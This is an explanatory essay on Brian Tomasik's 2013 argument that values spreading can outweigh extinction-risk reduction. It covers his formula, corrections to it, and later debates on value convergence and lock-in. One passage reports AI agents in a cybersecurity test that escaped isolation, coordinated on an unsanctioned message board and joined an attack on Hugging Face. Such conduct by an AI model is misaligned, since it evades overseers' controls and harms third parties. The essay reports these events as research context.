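# Brian Tomasik's "Values Spreading Is Often More Important than Extinction Risk"

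## What does the essay argue, and to whom?

*Values Spreading Is Often More Important than Extinction Risk* (2013) is an essay by Brian Tomasik, an American writer on ethics who gives priority to reducing suffering. He compares two ways of trying to improve the very long-run future. Extinction-risk reduction lowers the chance that humanity dies out before it can settle space. Values spreading, or moral advocacy, tries to get more people to hold a given moral view. Tomasik argues that people whose values are rare can often do more good by winning supporters for those values than by helping humanity survive.

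Tomasik published the essay on 6 April 2013 on his website, Essays on Reducing Suffering. At the time, he worked at Microsoft on ranking Bing search results. He tried out many of his ideas on Felicifia, a forum for utilitarians, who judge acts by how much happiness and suffering they cause. The essay seems to have started there, since Tomasik says in the first post of the thread *Values spreading often more important than extinction risk* that he has moved the text to his website. Someone then linked to it on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and artificial intelligence, where a reader's question led Tomasik to add a section.

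In July 2013 Tomasik co-founded the Foundational Research Institute, a think tank on reducing suffering in the long-run future. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Foundational Research Institute*, he ran a Facebook poll that month to name a new organisation for research on future suffering. This was about three months after the essay, but it would be a guess to say that the essay led to the institute.

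Tomasik argues that, for a great many values, caring about the far future doesn't imply that we should first make sure humanity survives. He was answering the many effective altruists (people who try to do as much good as they can with their time and money) who accepted that it does. Their view seems to follow from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument in "Astronomical Waste" that a civilisation spread through space could hold so many worthwhile lives that making sure it comes about matters far more than making it come about sooner.

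Tomasik's main example involves utilitronium, which is matter arranged to produce as much happiness as possible per unit of resources. It also depends on a difference among utilitarians. Compared with positive-leaning utilitarians, negative-leaning ones such as Tomasik give more weight to preventing suffering and less to creating happiness. His position belongs to suffering-focused ethics, the family of moral views that give priority to reducing suffering. People who hold these views worry especially about s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. For instance, a civilisation with enormous computing power might simulate huge numbers of minds in pain. The term "s-risk" came into use some years after 2013, but Tomasik already expresses the worry in the essay's opening sentence, where he explains why he has "mixed feelings" about reducing extinction risk.

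That sentence and the name of the website have made the essay easy to misread as a negative utilitarian's case against human survival, but its argument is meant for people with other values. Tomasik's example is Bob, who wants to maximise some good thing, Z, and expects people of the future to make vast amounts of it once they have turned whole solar systems into computers. In the more specific version, Bob is a positive-leaning utilitarian who wants a universe full of utilitronium. He thinks that survival is good and that space colonisation would be wonderful. Tomasik grants him these views and still tells him to work on something other than preventing extinction.

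When a LessWrong reader brought up Toby Ord's objections to negative utilitarianism, Tomasik replied that the essay "doesn't make any assumptions about negative utilitarianism". He had included remarks about his own views so that nobody would take him for a positive-leaning utilitarian, but the argument doesn't depend on them. On Felicifia, he wrote of utilitronium in *Values spreading often more important than extinction risk* that "I'm not actually out to sell the idea myself". He claimed only that people who care a lot about increasing pleasure should promote it, preferably under a better name.

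Tomasik had his own reason for wanting positive-leaning utilitarians to hear this. In *How to not support extinction-risk reduction*, a post he published on Felicifia on 21 March 2013 after first writing it for a private strategy forum of negative and negative-leaning utilitarians, he worried that promoting effective altruism would recruit new people to extinction-risk work. He thought that work might do more harm than good, though he gave a 25 to 30 per cent chance that even negative utilitarians should support it. He decided it was safest to talk to people who were already working on extinction risk. He wrote that even the most positive-leaning among them had strong reasons to try to improve the future and leave preventing extinction to others. He thought it quite feasible to persuade 3 per cent of them and could imagine persuading 25 per cent or more.

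The essay that followed sixteen days later makes much the same case to much the same people. A suspicious reader might therefore ask whether Tomasik was advising Bob or trying to get him out of the way. One might answer on Bob's behalf that this probably doesn't matter much, because Tomasik stated his motives on a public forum and Bob can check each premise for himself.

### The argument in words

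Tomasik gives the argument first in words and then as a short formula, in which the value of the future to Bob depends on the chance that humans colonise space multiplied by the share of people who support utilitronium. In words it has four steps:

1. Survival does not guarantee Z.
2. Few people want Z.
3. Nearly everyone already wants humanity to survive.
4. So an extra hour or dollar probably goes further on Z than on survival.

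Tomasik illustrates the gap between survival and Z with what Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, calls the "giant cheesecake fallacy". The fallacy is to infer what a powerful civilisation will do from what it could do, without asking whether anyone in it wants to. In Yudkowsky's joke, the future will be full of giant cheesecakes because a superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities and computing power keeps getting cheaper. Bob makes the same mistake when he reasons that a surviving humanity could create vast amounts of Z and concludes that he should work on survival.

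Few people want what Bob wants. Tomasik says most would find utilitronium boring and pointless, a universe of "wireheading" (stimulating the brain's reward system directly), and some would see it as a dystopia. If they shape the future, they will fill it with other things. Bob would place very little value on those things compared with utilitronium, which would produce happiness far more efficiently. In his March post, Tomasik suggested that the difference between a future with utilitronium and one without it could be a thousand times the difference between survival and extinction.

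Preventing extinction, by contrast, already has wide support, because people don't want to die or to see their children, their projects or their society die. Tomasik concedes that these motives produce less concern about extinction than a positive-leaning utilitarian would think it deserves, but he expects them to be enough for governments to spend "billions and billions" on safeguards. One more volunteer adds little to an effort of that size, and the forces it opposes are hard to shift. Tomasik describes promoting utilitronium as a much less exploited area, and he thinks people's values are easier to change than the odds of human extinction.

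A fair-minded extinction-risk worker might agree with the cheesecake point and still doubt what comes after it. Tomasik himself had given one reason for doubt. When a Felicifia user remarked in March that practically all powerful institutions want to preserve themselves, he answered that the incentives are distorted. Most people don't regard the death of everyone as much worse than the death of 99 per cent. For a single person, the end of the world is only a little worse than his own death, and people regularly accept some risk of death for better pay. So it is easy to imagine scientists risking life on Earth for their careers, companies for profit and governments for an edge over their rivals. If that is right, almost everyone can want survival while the world puts far too little into securing it, and the neglected work could be very valuable to Bob. The essay has only one sentence on this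 problem, and it needed more.

There is also a tension between the claims that most people find utilitronium repellent and that support for it is probably not hard to spread. A Felicifia user called Hedonic Treader, who was sympathetic to the project, advised dropping the word and describing simulated human minds enjoying things people already love, but said that most people reject even that idea. Tomasik can answer that he only needs to reach the people who would agree with the case for it but haven't heard it yet. When a view has only a handful of supporters, a few more make a large proportional difference. This answer is reasonable, but it relies on a guess about how many such people there are.

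The four steps also support a broader conclusion than the one in the title. Another Felicifia user, Arepo, broadly agreed with Tomasik but thought "values spreading" slightly too narrow, and that extinction-risk reduction should be compared with anything that improves life given that humanity survives. That might include starting a habit that makes people happy and spreads, as holding doors open may have done. Tomasik replied that people already approve of holding doors but not of utilitronium, and that he could think of no indirect method likely to beat direct advocacy per dollar. His preference for advocacy over every other way of improving the future is therefore an extra premise, which he supports by saying he hadn't thought of a better way. Bob could accept the whole argument against putting survival first and still choose to design political institutions, for example, instead of doing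 advocacy.

### Other values

Tomasik uses utilitronium as an illustration and says that the same reasoning applies to many other aims, including cheesecake. An egoist might think the best possible future would contain an enormous number of happy copies of himself, and should then put life extension, wealth and fame ahead of protecting the planet. Tomasik doubts, though, that most egoists want more than one of themselves, perhaps with a few backups. Someone who values a particular kind of knowledge, such as proofs in number theory, should notice that some civilisations would devote far more resources to it than others. A Christian who wants to win as many souls as possible could hope for vast numbers of tiny simulated minds that regard Jesus as their saviour.

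An ordinary human future would contain little of what each of these aims seeks, while a future run by enthusiasts would contain an enormous amount. The argument weakens if either condition fails. A person who wants roughly what everyone else wants, such as friendship, art and comfortable lives, gets most of it from survival alone and has much less reason to campaign for those values. The argument also changes for Tomasik's own values. Bob is choosing between two things he considers good, but someone who expects space colonisation to add to suffering on balance may not count a higher chance of it as a benefit.

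If the advice is good for Bob, it is equally good for the egoist, the number theorist and the missionary, and each of them would then leave the shared work of preventing extinction to others. Tomasik raises this problem in the essay, and he later added a note disowning the piece to the extent that it encourages people with different values to work against each other.

### Who pays for survival?

Tomasik added one section, Objection 4, after the LessWrong discussion. He had written that almost everyone has some incentive to invest in preventing extinction. A reader asked who these people were, what they were working on and what their budget was. Tomasik called this a good point.

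Tomasik replied that plenty of work lowers the risk of extinction without going by that name, such as biosecurity, limits on the spread of nuclear weapons, and efforts to prevent hostility between states. He wrote that AI safety was not yet attracting large sums, but he expected that to change once more AIs had escaped human control and done limited, local damage. He estimated that more than 99 per cent of catastrophic risks stop short of extinction, so he expected governments to get early warnings and to spend more once catastrophes began to hurt people.

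The forecast has held up well. As a baseline from close to the essay's date, AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* reports that in 2014 two organisations, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, did almost all the work on AI safety and spent $1.75 million between them. The local trouble has since occurred. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, reported in August that roughly 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to work in isolation had found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board. OpenAI had been running them on a difficult cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

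Government money has followed. The British government's October 2026 package includes an additional £120 million for the AI Security Institute, which tests AI systems and researches their risks, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). That is about $161 million, or roughly ninety times what the whole field spent in 2014, before adjusting for inflation. Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) puts the full package at around £600 million, largely for defence against health and security threats from AI. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* places the announcement amid growing concern after security incidents in the testing of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, which is close to the mechanism Tomasik described.

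Some of the growth had other causes. AI Impacts estimates that spending roughly doubled in 2015 and reached perhaps $6.6 million in 2016, long before the Hugging Face attack. Also, much of the British money is for detecting pathogens and defending computer networks, and only part of that is relevant to extinction.

A LessWrong commenter objected to the forecast on different grounds, arguing that by the time anyone sees an AI out of control, it is too late to start on safety because the AI could copy itself into computers all over the world. Tomasik thought it unlikely that AI would go from harmless to superhuman within days. He expected plenty of "not-quite-superhuman AIs" to cause havoc along the way, and the Hugging Face attack looks very much like what he had in mind. In his reply, he didn't address the harder question of whether governments that wait for such warnings leave themselves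 enough time.

A correct forecast also doesn't make the advice right for 2013. Tomasik's last answer to Objection 4 is that budgets matter less than what money can buy, and he thinks it buys more in utilitronium advocacy because nobody has yet taken the easiest opportunities there. But AI safety, with two organisations and $1.75 million a year, presumably had easy opportunities too. If it was going to attract serious government money later, the few people who entered the field early may have had unusual influence over how that money was spent. Bob could therefore have accepted the forecast in 2013 and taken it as a reason to go into AI safety at once.

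## Does the arithmetic support the conclusion?

To choose between AI safety and advocacy, Bob needs some idea of what his money would achieve in each. Tomasik offers a short formula in which N people compete to shape the future, U of them want utilitronium, and P is the probability that humans colonise space. He measures value by Bob's standard, on which a universe full of utilitronium is worth 1 and an empty one is worth 0. At first he also assigns roughly 0 to a universe full of the other things people want.

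Suppose humans do colonise space. If each of the N people has an equal chance of deciding the outcome, the chance of utilitronium is U/N. If they divide up the resources equally instead, utilitronium gets a U/N share. Either way, the expected value of the future to Bob is:

P × U/N

Suppose Bob's budget cuts extinction risk by X per cent. Tomasik treats this as raising P by X per cent of its current value, so Bob gains X × P × U/N. If the same budget raises the number of supporters by Y per cent, he gains Y × P × U/N. Everything except X and Y cancels, so Bob should pick the option with the larger percentage.

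Tomasik guesses that a multi-million-dollar extinction-risk organisation would be lucky to achieve X = 0.1 per cent, while a similar organisation promoting utilitronium could plausibly achieve Y = 1, 5 or 10 per cent. If P is 40 per cent, which is within the range he thinks likely, and one person in a hundred wants utilitronium, the future is worth 0.004 to Bob. The extinction-risk organisation adds 0.000004 to that, and the utilitronium organisation adds 0.00004 to 0.0004, or 10 to 100 times as much.

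A small U/N reduces the payoff from advocacy by exactly as much as it reduces the value of survival to Bob. Rarity therefore favours advocacy only because enlarging a small group by 1 per cent takes very few converts. If Bob wins C converts, his gain is P × C/N, and advocacy is better whenever C is larger than X × U. With X at 0.1 per cent, he has to win more than one new supporter for every thousand existing ones.

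A popular cause needs many converts to increase its support by even a small percentage. Tomasik imagines 50 million supporters among 500 million people competing to shape the future, and an organisation that wins 50,000 more. This increases support by only 0.1 per cent, the same as his guess for X, so spreading values no longer has an advantage over reducing extinction risk. If there were only 5,000 supporters to begin with, five converts would produce the same percentage increase.

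### What is an ordinary future worth?

Five converts seems too easy, and it is. The formula so far gives no value to any future without utilitronium. When supporters are very rare, nearly all the futures in which humanity survives are of that kind, and even a little value in each of them adds up. Tomasik therefore adds E, the value to Bob of a future without utilitronium. Extinction work now gains about X × P × (U/N + E), because survival brings Bob something even when his side loses. Dividing this by the gain from advocacy gives the ratio of the two:

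(X/Y) × [1 + E/(U/N)]

Advocacy is better when the ratio is below 1. In Tomasik's example, U/N is 1 in 100,000 and E is 1 in 10,000, so the ratio is 11X/Y. If X is 0.1 per cent, Y must exceed 1.1 per cent, or 55 converts for a movement of 5,000. Tomasik thinks a movement this small could easily do much better, and suggests that X/Y could be 1/1000 or lower. That would require at least 5,000 converts, which would double the movement.

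In this example, ten elevenths of what Bob expects to gain from survival comes from futures he considers almost worthless, so the result is very sensitive to E. The table holds N at 500 million, U at 5,000 and X at 0.1 per cent.

| Value of an ordinary future (E) | Converts needed to break even | Growth in supporters (Y) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 55 | 1.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 505 | 10.1% |
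| 1 in 100 | 5,005 | about 100% |
| 1 in 10 | 50,005 | about 1,000% |

Tomasik suggested a thousandfold gap in his March 2013 post, which implies an E of about 1 in 1,000. At that value, the advocates need to increase the number of supporters by slightly more than 10 per cent, the top of his original range. If E is 1 in 10, they need about 50,000 converts, ten times the number of existing supporters. This rises to about 55,600 when we account for each convert also displacing some of the ordinary future that Bob now values.

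So Bob has to be confident that ordinary futures are nearly worthless by comparison. Tomasik thinks E is probably below 1 in 1,000, though he allows that the gap may be only "a few orders of magnitude". An E that low is plausible for someone who is sure that we should simply add up happiness. But suppose Bob gives a 10 per cent chance to the view that a future of friendship, art and comfortable lives would be about as good as utilitronium. If he averages across the two views, E is already about 0.1. Philosophers disagree about whether one can average across moral views, but if Bob does, he will find it hard to keep E below 1 in 1,000.

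E could also be negative, although Tomasik's formula assumes it isn't. If U/N is 1 in 100,000, work to prevent extinction would do harm by Bob's standard even if an ordinary future were worse than an empty universe by just over 1/100,000 of utilitronium's value. Bob would deny that an ordinary future is that bad, but many people who put suffering first would not.

### Cutting the risk by X per cent

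The first step of the derivation contains a slip. Tomasik says that Bob reduces extinction risk by X per cent, and that the absolute reduction is X × P. But P is the probability that humans colonise space. If extinction is the only thing that could stop them, the risk of extinction is 1 − P, and cutting it by X per cent raises P by X × (1 − P).

On Tomasik's version, advocacy with Y = 1 per cent is always ten times as valuable as extinction work with X = 0.1 per cent. On the corrected version, the ratio depends heavily on P. E is set back to zero for these figures.

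| P | Rise in P, Tomasik's version | Rise in P, corrected | Advantage of advocacy, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.0009 | 1.1 times |
| 0.4 | 0.0004 | 0.0006 | 6.7 times |
| 0.9 | 0.0009 | 0.0001 | 90 times |

The correction favours extinction work when P is below one half and advocacy when P is above it. Tomasik guessed that P was above 10 per cent and maybe above 40, so the tenfold advantage almost disappears at the lower end of his range.

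Humanity might also survive and never settle space. If the risk of extinction is 20 per cent and survivors have an even chance of colonising space, P is again 0.4. But a 0.1 per cent relative cut in the risk then raises P by only 0.0001, and advocacy is ahead by a factor of 40 instead of 6.7. Bob therefore needs an estimate of the extinction risk itself as well as P.

### Where do the numbers come from?

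Apart from that slip, the algebra is sound. The inputs are guesses, and anyone who disagrees with Tomasik about them can get the opposite answer from the same formula.

For Y, Tomasik cites no campaign that had won supporters for an unusual moral view at a known cost. His 50 million example assumes that a multi-million-dollar organisation might win 50,000 people. If its budget were $5 million, that would be $100 each. This seems very cheap for someone who will still be pressing for utilitronium when the decision comes, though it may be reasonable for a signature on a petition. As for X, the whole AI safety field spent $1.75 million in 2014, so an organisation with several million dollars would have been larger than the rest of the field combined. It might well have achieved more than X = 0.1 per cent. If X were 1 per cent, every break-even figure in the first table would be ten times higher.

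The formula also gives everyone who shapes the future an equal say. Under majority rule, going from 5,000 supporters to 10,000 out of 500 million would change nothing. If a small group controlled a singleton (a single decision-making power at the highest level in the world), one convert inside the group could matter more than 50,000 outside it. Equal influence is a reasonable starting point when nobody knows how people will make these decisions, but it doesn't account for who the converts are, and Bob might do better to spend his whole budget on a few dozen carefully chosen people.

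Two further simplifications favour advocacy. Tomasik treats new supporters today as if they were new supporters when the future is decided, although he says in a footnote that U/N refers to the far future. He also leaves out the possibility that groups with other values will recruit in response.

### Surviving and flourishing

Twelve years later, the philosopher William MacAskill and the economist Philip Trammell published a model with the same basic structure in *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), a supplement to an essay series from the research organisation Forethought. They approximate the value of the future as Surviving × Flourishing. Surviving is the probability of getting through this century without a near-total loss of value. Flourishing is the expected value of the future if we get through, as a share of the value of the best future humanity could feasibly achieve, which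 they define as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things might go.

For illustration, *Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025) sets Surviving at 80 per cent and Flourishing at 10 per cent. Removing all the risk to survival would then add 20 percentage points to our chance of a future 10 per cent as good as it could be, a gain of 2 per cent of the best feasible future. Making every surviving future as good as possible would give us an 80 per cent chance of an extra 90 percentage points of value, a gain of 72 per cent, or 36 times as much. Raising Flourishing from 10 to just 12.5 per cent would do as much good as eliminating all the risk to survival.

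The factor of 36 is the same whether one solves all of each problem or 1 per cent of it. A 1 per cent cut in the risk raises Surviving from 80 to 80.2 per cent, while a 1 per cent cut in the shortfall raises Flourishing from 10 to 10.9 per cent. MacAskill and Trammell measure progress on survival against the remaining risk, a step Tomasik got wrong.

They also measure progress on flourishing against the remaining shortfall, whereas Tomasik measures growth in the number of supporters. The two measures differ greatly when a view is rare. If 5,000 people out of 500 million want utilitronium, a 1 per cent increase in supporters is 50 people, while closing 1 per cent of the gap between current and universal support takes about 5 million more. The size of a problem can therefore be a very poor guide to what the next million dollars will achieve.

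MacAskill and Trammell deal with this by estimating neglectedness and tractability separately. They think flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than survival, partly for a reason close to Tomasik's. They expect spending on survival to rise as the dangers become clearer. The American government values a statistical life at about $10 million. By that standard, Americans should be willing to pay over $1 trillion to take a tenth of a percentage point off the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone in the country. Hardly anyone cares as much about putting distant solar systems to their best use.

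But MacAskill and Trammell also think the wish to survive may make extinction risk easier to reduce, which counts against Tomasik's belief that values are easier to change than the odds of extinction. If people already want to avoid extinction but don't realise how large the risk is, informing them may be easier than making them care about something they don't care about now. MacAskill and Trammell think work on flourishing is 10 to 100 times less tractable than work on survival, so they think this roughly cancels the advantage of its being more neglected.

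The remaining factor is scale, where they put the difference at around 100 times after allowing for uncertainty about the inputs. Simple multiplication would then put flourishing well ahead of survival. Even if flourishing were only 10 times more neglected and 100 times less tractable, it would still be ahead by a factor of ten. Yet they claim only that flourishing is at least "in the same ballpark" as survival. MacAskill explains that tractability is the strongest argument against his position and the reason he isn't confident that flourishing should come first. He evidently doesn't fully trust the multiplication, which seems sensible.

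MacAskill and Trammell add an argument that would also help Tomasik's case. A world that needs saving from catastrophe is probably badly run. Suppose we are equally likely to be in a well-run world, with Flourishing at 19 per cent and a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe, or a badly run one, with Flourishing at 1 per cent and a 38 per cent risk. Flourishing averages 10 per cent. But if we learn that our work has just prevented a catastrophe, we are 95 per cent likely to be in the badly run world, and our estimate of Flourishing falls to 1.9 per cent. On these invented numbers, extinction work is worth about a fifth of what it first seemed. Tomasik's formula multiplies P by U/N as though the two were unrelated. If the worlds that most need saving are also the least open to Bob's values, the formula overstates what Bob gains by saving them.

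The resemblance has limits. Flourishing covers anything that might improve the future, including rules for settling space, rights for digital minds and preventing AI-enabled coups, so the model doesn't support advocacy in particular. MacAskill also warns that it would be "a great mistake" to commit today to a particular vision of the ideal future, and Bob has a very particular vision. The supplement's bibliography doesn't list Tomasik's essay, and the two models may well have separate origins.

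### The 2025 debate

Five months before that series appeared, the Effective Altruism Forum debated much the same choice in its *Existential Choices Debate Week*, from 17 to 23 March 2025. Participants placed themselves on a scale according to whether they thought extra effort would do more good by reducing the chance of extinction or by improving the futures in which we survive. The organisers' wrap-up, *Best of*, shows the final vote as an image without a written tally, but many voters explained their reasoning.

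In the forum's *Discussion Thread*, several people who favoured extinction work gave tractability as their main reason. One thought that improving good futures was probably more important but "much less tractable". Another couldn't think of any other way to shape the future that would be supported by as many moral views as preventing extinction. But one voter roughly agreed with Tomasik that most people already want to avoid extinction, while few are thinking about the very long term. A sceptic replied to a similar comment that the left, environmentalists and libertarians are all trying to steer humanity in a better direction, so this work may be less neglected than effective altruists suppose. That is a fair objection to the general claim, but it doesn't apply to promoting utilitronium, which none of those movements does.

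Voters also disagreed widely about the risk itself. One put the chance of extinction within five years above 50 per cent unless people did more to prevent it, while another put the chance of doom within twenty years at about 0.5 per cent. If each figure were the total risk, cutting it by the same proportion would produce a percentage increase in the chance of survival about 200 times as large for the first voter as for the second. Two people could therefore agree on everything else in Tomasik's formula and still give Bob opposite advice.

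Some of the disagreement came from the wording. The *Discussion Thread* defined "our" extinction as that of all intelligent life originating on Earth, so an AI that killed every human and then built its own civilisation might not count. One voter therefore classed nearly all work on existential risk from AI as improving the future, while another ignored the definition and voted as if such a takeover were extinction. MacAskill and Trammell later classed classic AI takeover as a survival issue, because it would destroy almost all the value of the future. The same AI safety research could therefore have counted mainly as work on the quality of the future in March and as work on survival in August.

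## Would values spread today still matter in the far future?

Bob's converts help him only if they, or people who agree with them, are still around when someone decides what to do with the galaxy. Tomasik grants in his footnote on U/N that the far-future share of supporters may rise without anyone's help, and that it may fall back after Bob raises it. Bob could therefore waste his money by promoting values that would have won anyway or that die out before they can do any good.

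### Would good values win without help?

Objection 1 in the essay is that people will work out the right things to value as they become more intelligent and rational. Tomasik replies that the need to survive makes organisms more intelligent because they all must cope with the same real world, but he sees no comparable pressure towards the things he cares about. Tastes in fashion, music, theology and ethics have shifted throughout history, and he expects that without advocacy his own values would be held by only a tiny minority or vanish.

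The objection can weaken Bob's case even if it is probably wrong. Suppose he sees a 10 per cent chance that reflection will bring nearly everyone round to utilitronium, so that survival brings at least that chance of the best possible future. With 5,000 supporters among 500 million people, X at 0.1 per cent and E at zero, he needs about 55,600 converts to break even instead of five. If he puts the chance of convergence at 1 in 1,000, he still needs about 500. The objection matters less for a more popular cause. With 5 million supporters, the same 10 per cent chance raises the break-even from 5,000 converts to about 60,600, but that would increase the number of supporters by only 1.2 per cent.

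Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment, gave a reason for optimism in February 2013, a few weeks before Tomasik's essay. He thinks it is a mistake to expect competition to strip away everything except self-interest, as many people do. In December 2025, Millidge described a recent version of this worry in *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, in which AIs copy themselves very quickly and compete for resources, and values that don't help them spread disappear. Christiano argues that someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people has as much reason to gather and defend resources as someone who wants to fill it with copies of himself. He thinks competition rewards patience, since patient investors end up with more of the wealth, and people who care about the future may have more children in order to influence it.

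History hasn't worked like this, Christiano says, because people can't reliably pass on their values. Children differ from their parents, and a foundation drifts towards the values of the staff it can hire. Machine intelligence could remove that limit by letting people choose what their successors want.

Christiano expected the remaining long-term preferences to suit him fairly well. He guessed that a world built on a bargain among them would be perhaps 10 times worse by his standards than one built on his own values, and probably not 1,000 times worse. In Tomasik's formula, 10 times worse means an E of 0.1. But selection for patience can't support this guess, since a patient cheesecake lover gathers resources as diligently as a patient utilitarian. He relied instead on his impression that people's values wouldn't differ too much on reflection, and he admitted that his data came mostly from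 academics and intellectuals.

Crawford (2024) tests the argument with a model from evolutionary game theory in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, a paper from the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies s-risks. Each group's share of the population, x, changes at the rate x × (f − f̄), where f is how fast the group spreads and f̄ is the population average. Suppose people who care about the far future and roughly share Christiano's values start at 1 per cent of the population. If they spread 50 per cent faster each year than people who care only about the short term, they make up 10 per cent within five years and 60 per cent within ten.

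Crawford then adds fanatics, who also care about the far future but want something terrible. They start at 0.2 per cent and spread 20 per cent faster than Christiano's allies. The allies' share peaks at just over 20 per cent and then falls, while the fanatics keep growing. Crawford admits that no group is likely to keep such an advantage permanently. But fanatical movements have spread very quickly in times of fear and crisis, and they may seize power without many followers. Christiano's allies may also hesitate to act drastically because they worry about being wrong. Crawford concludes that we have no principled way to put precise odds on a good future, but does not show that the fanatics will win.

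Michael Dickens had generally agreed that spreading values was the most important thing to do, and he gave his whole donations budget for 2014 to an animal charity, The Humane League. In 2015 he tentatively changed his mind and became more optimistic. He cited Steven Pinker's case that people have become less violent and Peter Singer's that their compassion has widened. He also thought that people reject utilitarian conclusions mainly because of well-understood biases, such as an inability to imagine enormous happiness or to add up small benefits across huge numbers of people. He didn't expect ordinary training in rationality to fix these biases, but he thought future technology might, by letting people feel what it is like to be a chicken or experience far more happiness than a human can now.

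If Dickens is right, Bob need not worry, because people who try enormous happiness will want more of it. A commenter replied that if we could modify people to see how amazing paperclips are, they should accept a second of extreme suffering in exchange for two paperclips. Dickens answered that giving people a new experience and letting them judge it is different from editing their preferences. The commenter also wondered why LessWrong, where people work hard at overcoming bias, has so few hedonistic utilitarians. Dickens said that knowing about a bias doesn't make anyone immune to it. That is true, but this reply makes his prediction very hard to test, since he can always say that people who disagree are still biased.

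They also disagreed about what it would mean for Bob to be wrong. Dickens said he would doubt his view if people still rejected it after losing their biases. The commenter thought this attitude made advocacy much less promising, and that someone who simply cares about what he cares about now has more reason to spread his values. Before he spends anything, Bob should probably decide whether he should become less certain of his values if two-thirds of humanity still disagreed after thorough reflection, a question another commenter raised in a discussion of *A longtermist critique of “The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive”*.

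In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, the article criticized there, Brauner and Grosse-Holz are more cautiously optimistic. They compare what future agents will want for the world with what we would want after careful reflection. Future agents might value the same things, things we regard as neutral, or exactly the things we regard as bad. They will probably have more intelligence, knowledge and time for reflection than we do, which makes agreement more likely. If their preferences drift instead, they are very unlikely to end up exactly opposed to ours, because so many other preferences are possible. Brauner and Grosse-Holz therefore expect the future to be good on most views, except those that give strong priority to preventing suffering.

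This is a reason to think survival is good, which Bob already believes, but it does little to show that his values will win. He worries that agents who want things he regards as neutral, such as cheesecake, will fill the universe with them. A future can be better than nothing in expectation and still have an E of 1 in 1,000.

Anthony DiGiovanni, who wrote the critique, even doubts that the future will be better than nothing. Future people might know more about ethics than we do and still make a world that is bad on balance. A species that thought existence wasn't worth the suffering would leave few descendants, so any civilisation that lasts may be biased towards spreading life. A prediction in 1921 that moral progress would stop humans from causing much more suffering would have been badly wrong, because of factory farming. DiGiovanni also points out that many people think a good future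 needs a complicated mixture of things, while pain is bad by itself. For them, a future that narrowly misses the right mixture could easily be worse than an empty universe.

Tomasik gets more direct support from Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), in which Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill argue that we shouldn't expect people to converge on the right values. We judge history by values that came from it, so it's unsurprising that it looks like progress to us. Liberal values may have spread because of who industrialised first or who won the Second World War, or because they suited an economy that advanced AI will replace. Much of the progress against discrimination also came from people who protested and organised on their own behalf, but chickens can't do that, and people could design digital minds that never complain.

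Moorhouse and MacAskill also think that today's agreement is shallow. Nearly everyone wants health and wealth because they are useful for almost any purpose. A hedonist and someone who thinks a good life consists of satisfied preferences can both support curing diseases. But if each controlled a galaxy, they may build very different things. The hedonist might fill theirs with undifferentiated bliss, with hardly any preferences to satisfy.

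Superintelligent advisers might not lead people to agree on values. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect any objective moral truths to strike most people as alien, and people may refuse to act on them or even to learn them. If there are no such truths, people who start from different intuitions have little reason to arrive at the same values. Even two classical utilitarians would have to agree on which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently.

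This is also a problem for Bob, because after enough reflection, 5,000 supporters of utilitronium might want 5,000 kinds of it, each nearly worthless to supporters of the other kinds. If he expects less convergence, he has less to fear from Objection 1, but he can also rely less on his own converts.

Even without convergence, an ordinary future might still be worth something, since groups that disagree may be able to trade. MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, given survival, at less than 1 per cent of what it could be, but raised his estimate to between 5 and 10 per cent because of the arguments in the essay. He is judging by his own values, but if Bob used the same range for E, Bob would need roughly 26,000 to 56,000 converts.

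### Would the effect fade?

Objection 2 is that if values change so easily, Bob's work will have no lasting effect. Tomasik largely concedes this. He thinks it "very likely" that random drift or Darwinian forces will eventually destroy our values. But he sees some chance of lock-in, in which a civilisation's governing values become fixed for a very long time. A singleton might arise in the next few centuries and preserve its goals indefinitely. Or civilisations in distant regions of space might each preserve their own, if none can conquer the others.

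Almost everyone would want their goals to last, so Tomasik suggests treating a failure of lock-in as another extinction risk and including it in P. He isn't sure he wants lock-in, because he can't tell whether a future run by humans would contain more suffering than a more alien one. Bob should want lock-in, since utilitronium is unlikely without it.

Fading can defeat Bob's argument. If his organisation increases the number of supporters by 1 per cent, but only a tenth of that increase lasts until the decision, Y is 0.1 per cent, which is equal to X instead of ten times as large. With P at 0.4, the corrected formula then makes advocacy about two-thirds as good as extinction work, down from 6.7 times as good.

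Tomasik could reply that his Y already allows for fading, since he says in a footnote that advocacy could plausibly change the far-future share by at least a single-digit percentage. But his figure of 50,000 new supporters for a few million dollars seems to be an estimate of people won over today, and he gives no separate estimate of how much of that support would last.

Dickens thought a tenfold discount was about right. He quoted Christiano as saying that if another 10 per cent of the world came to share Christiano's values, the value of the future would increase by less than 1 per cent. Because that figure measures the value of the future, part of it may reflect how good Christiano expected the future to be anyway. In *Against moral advocacy*, Christiano (2013) does call lasting change of this kind "far-fetched", but his main objection is that it wouldn't be particularly desirable even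 if it were possible.

How much of Bob's work survives depends on how soon lock-in comes. If, purely for illustration, half the effect disappears every fifty years, about three-quarters is left after twenty years, a quarter after a century, and about 6 per cent after two centuries. If lock-in came only after Tomasik's "next few centuries", nearly all of the effect would be gone.

### How soon could values lock in?

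In 2015 Dickens thought extinction was the more urgent problem. He put the chance that civilisation collapses within a century at perhaps 20 per cent, counting any collapse that rules out a very good future. Values already seemed to him to be improving, so he thought work on them could wait. Survival would give people more time to find the right values, and people who disagreed about values could all support it. He considered lock-in, but thought we were considerably more likely to go extinct than to survive and get stuck with bad values.

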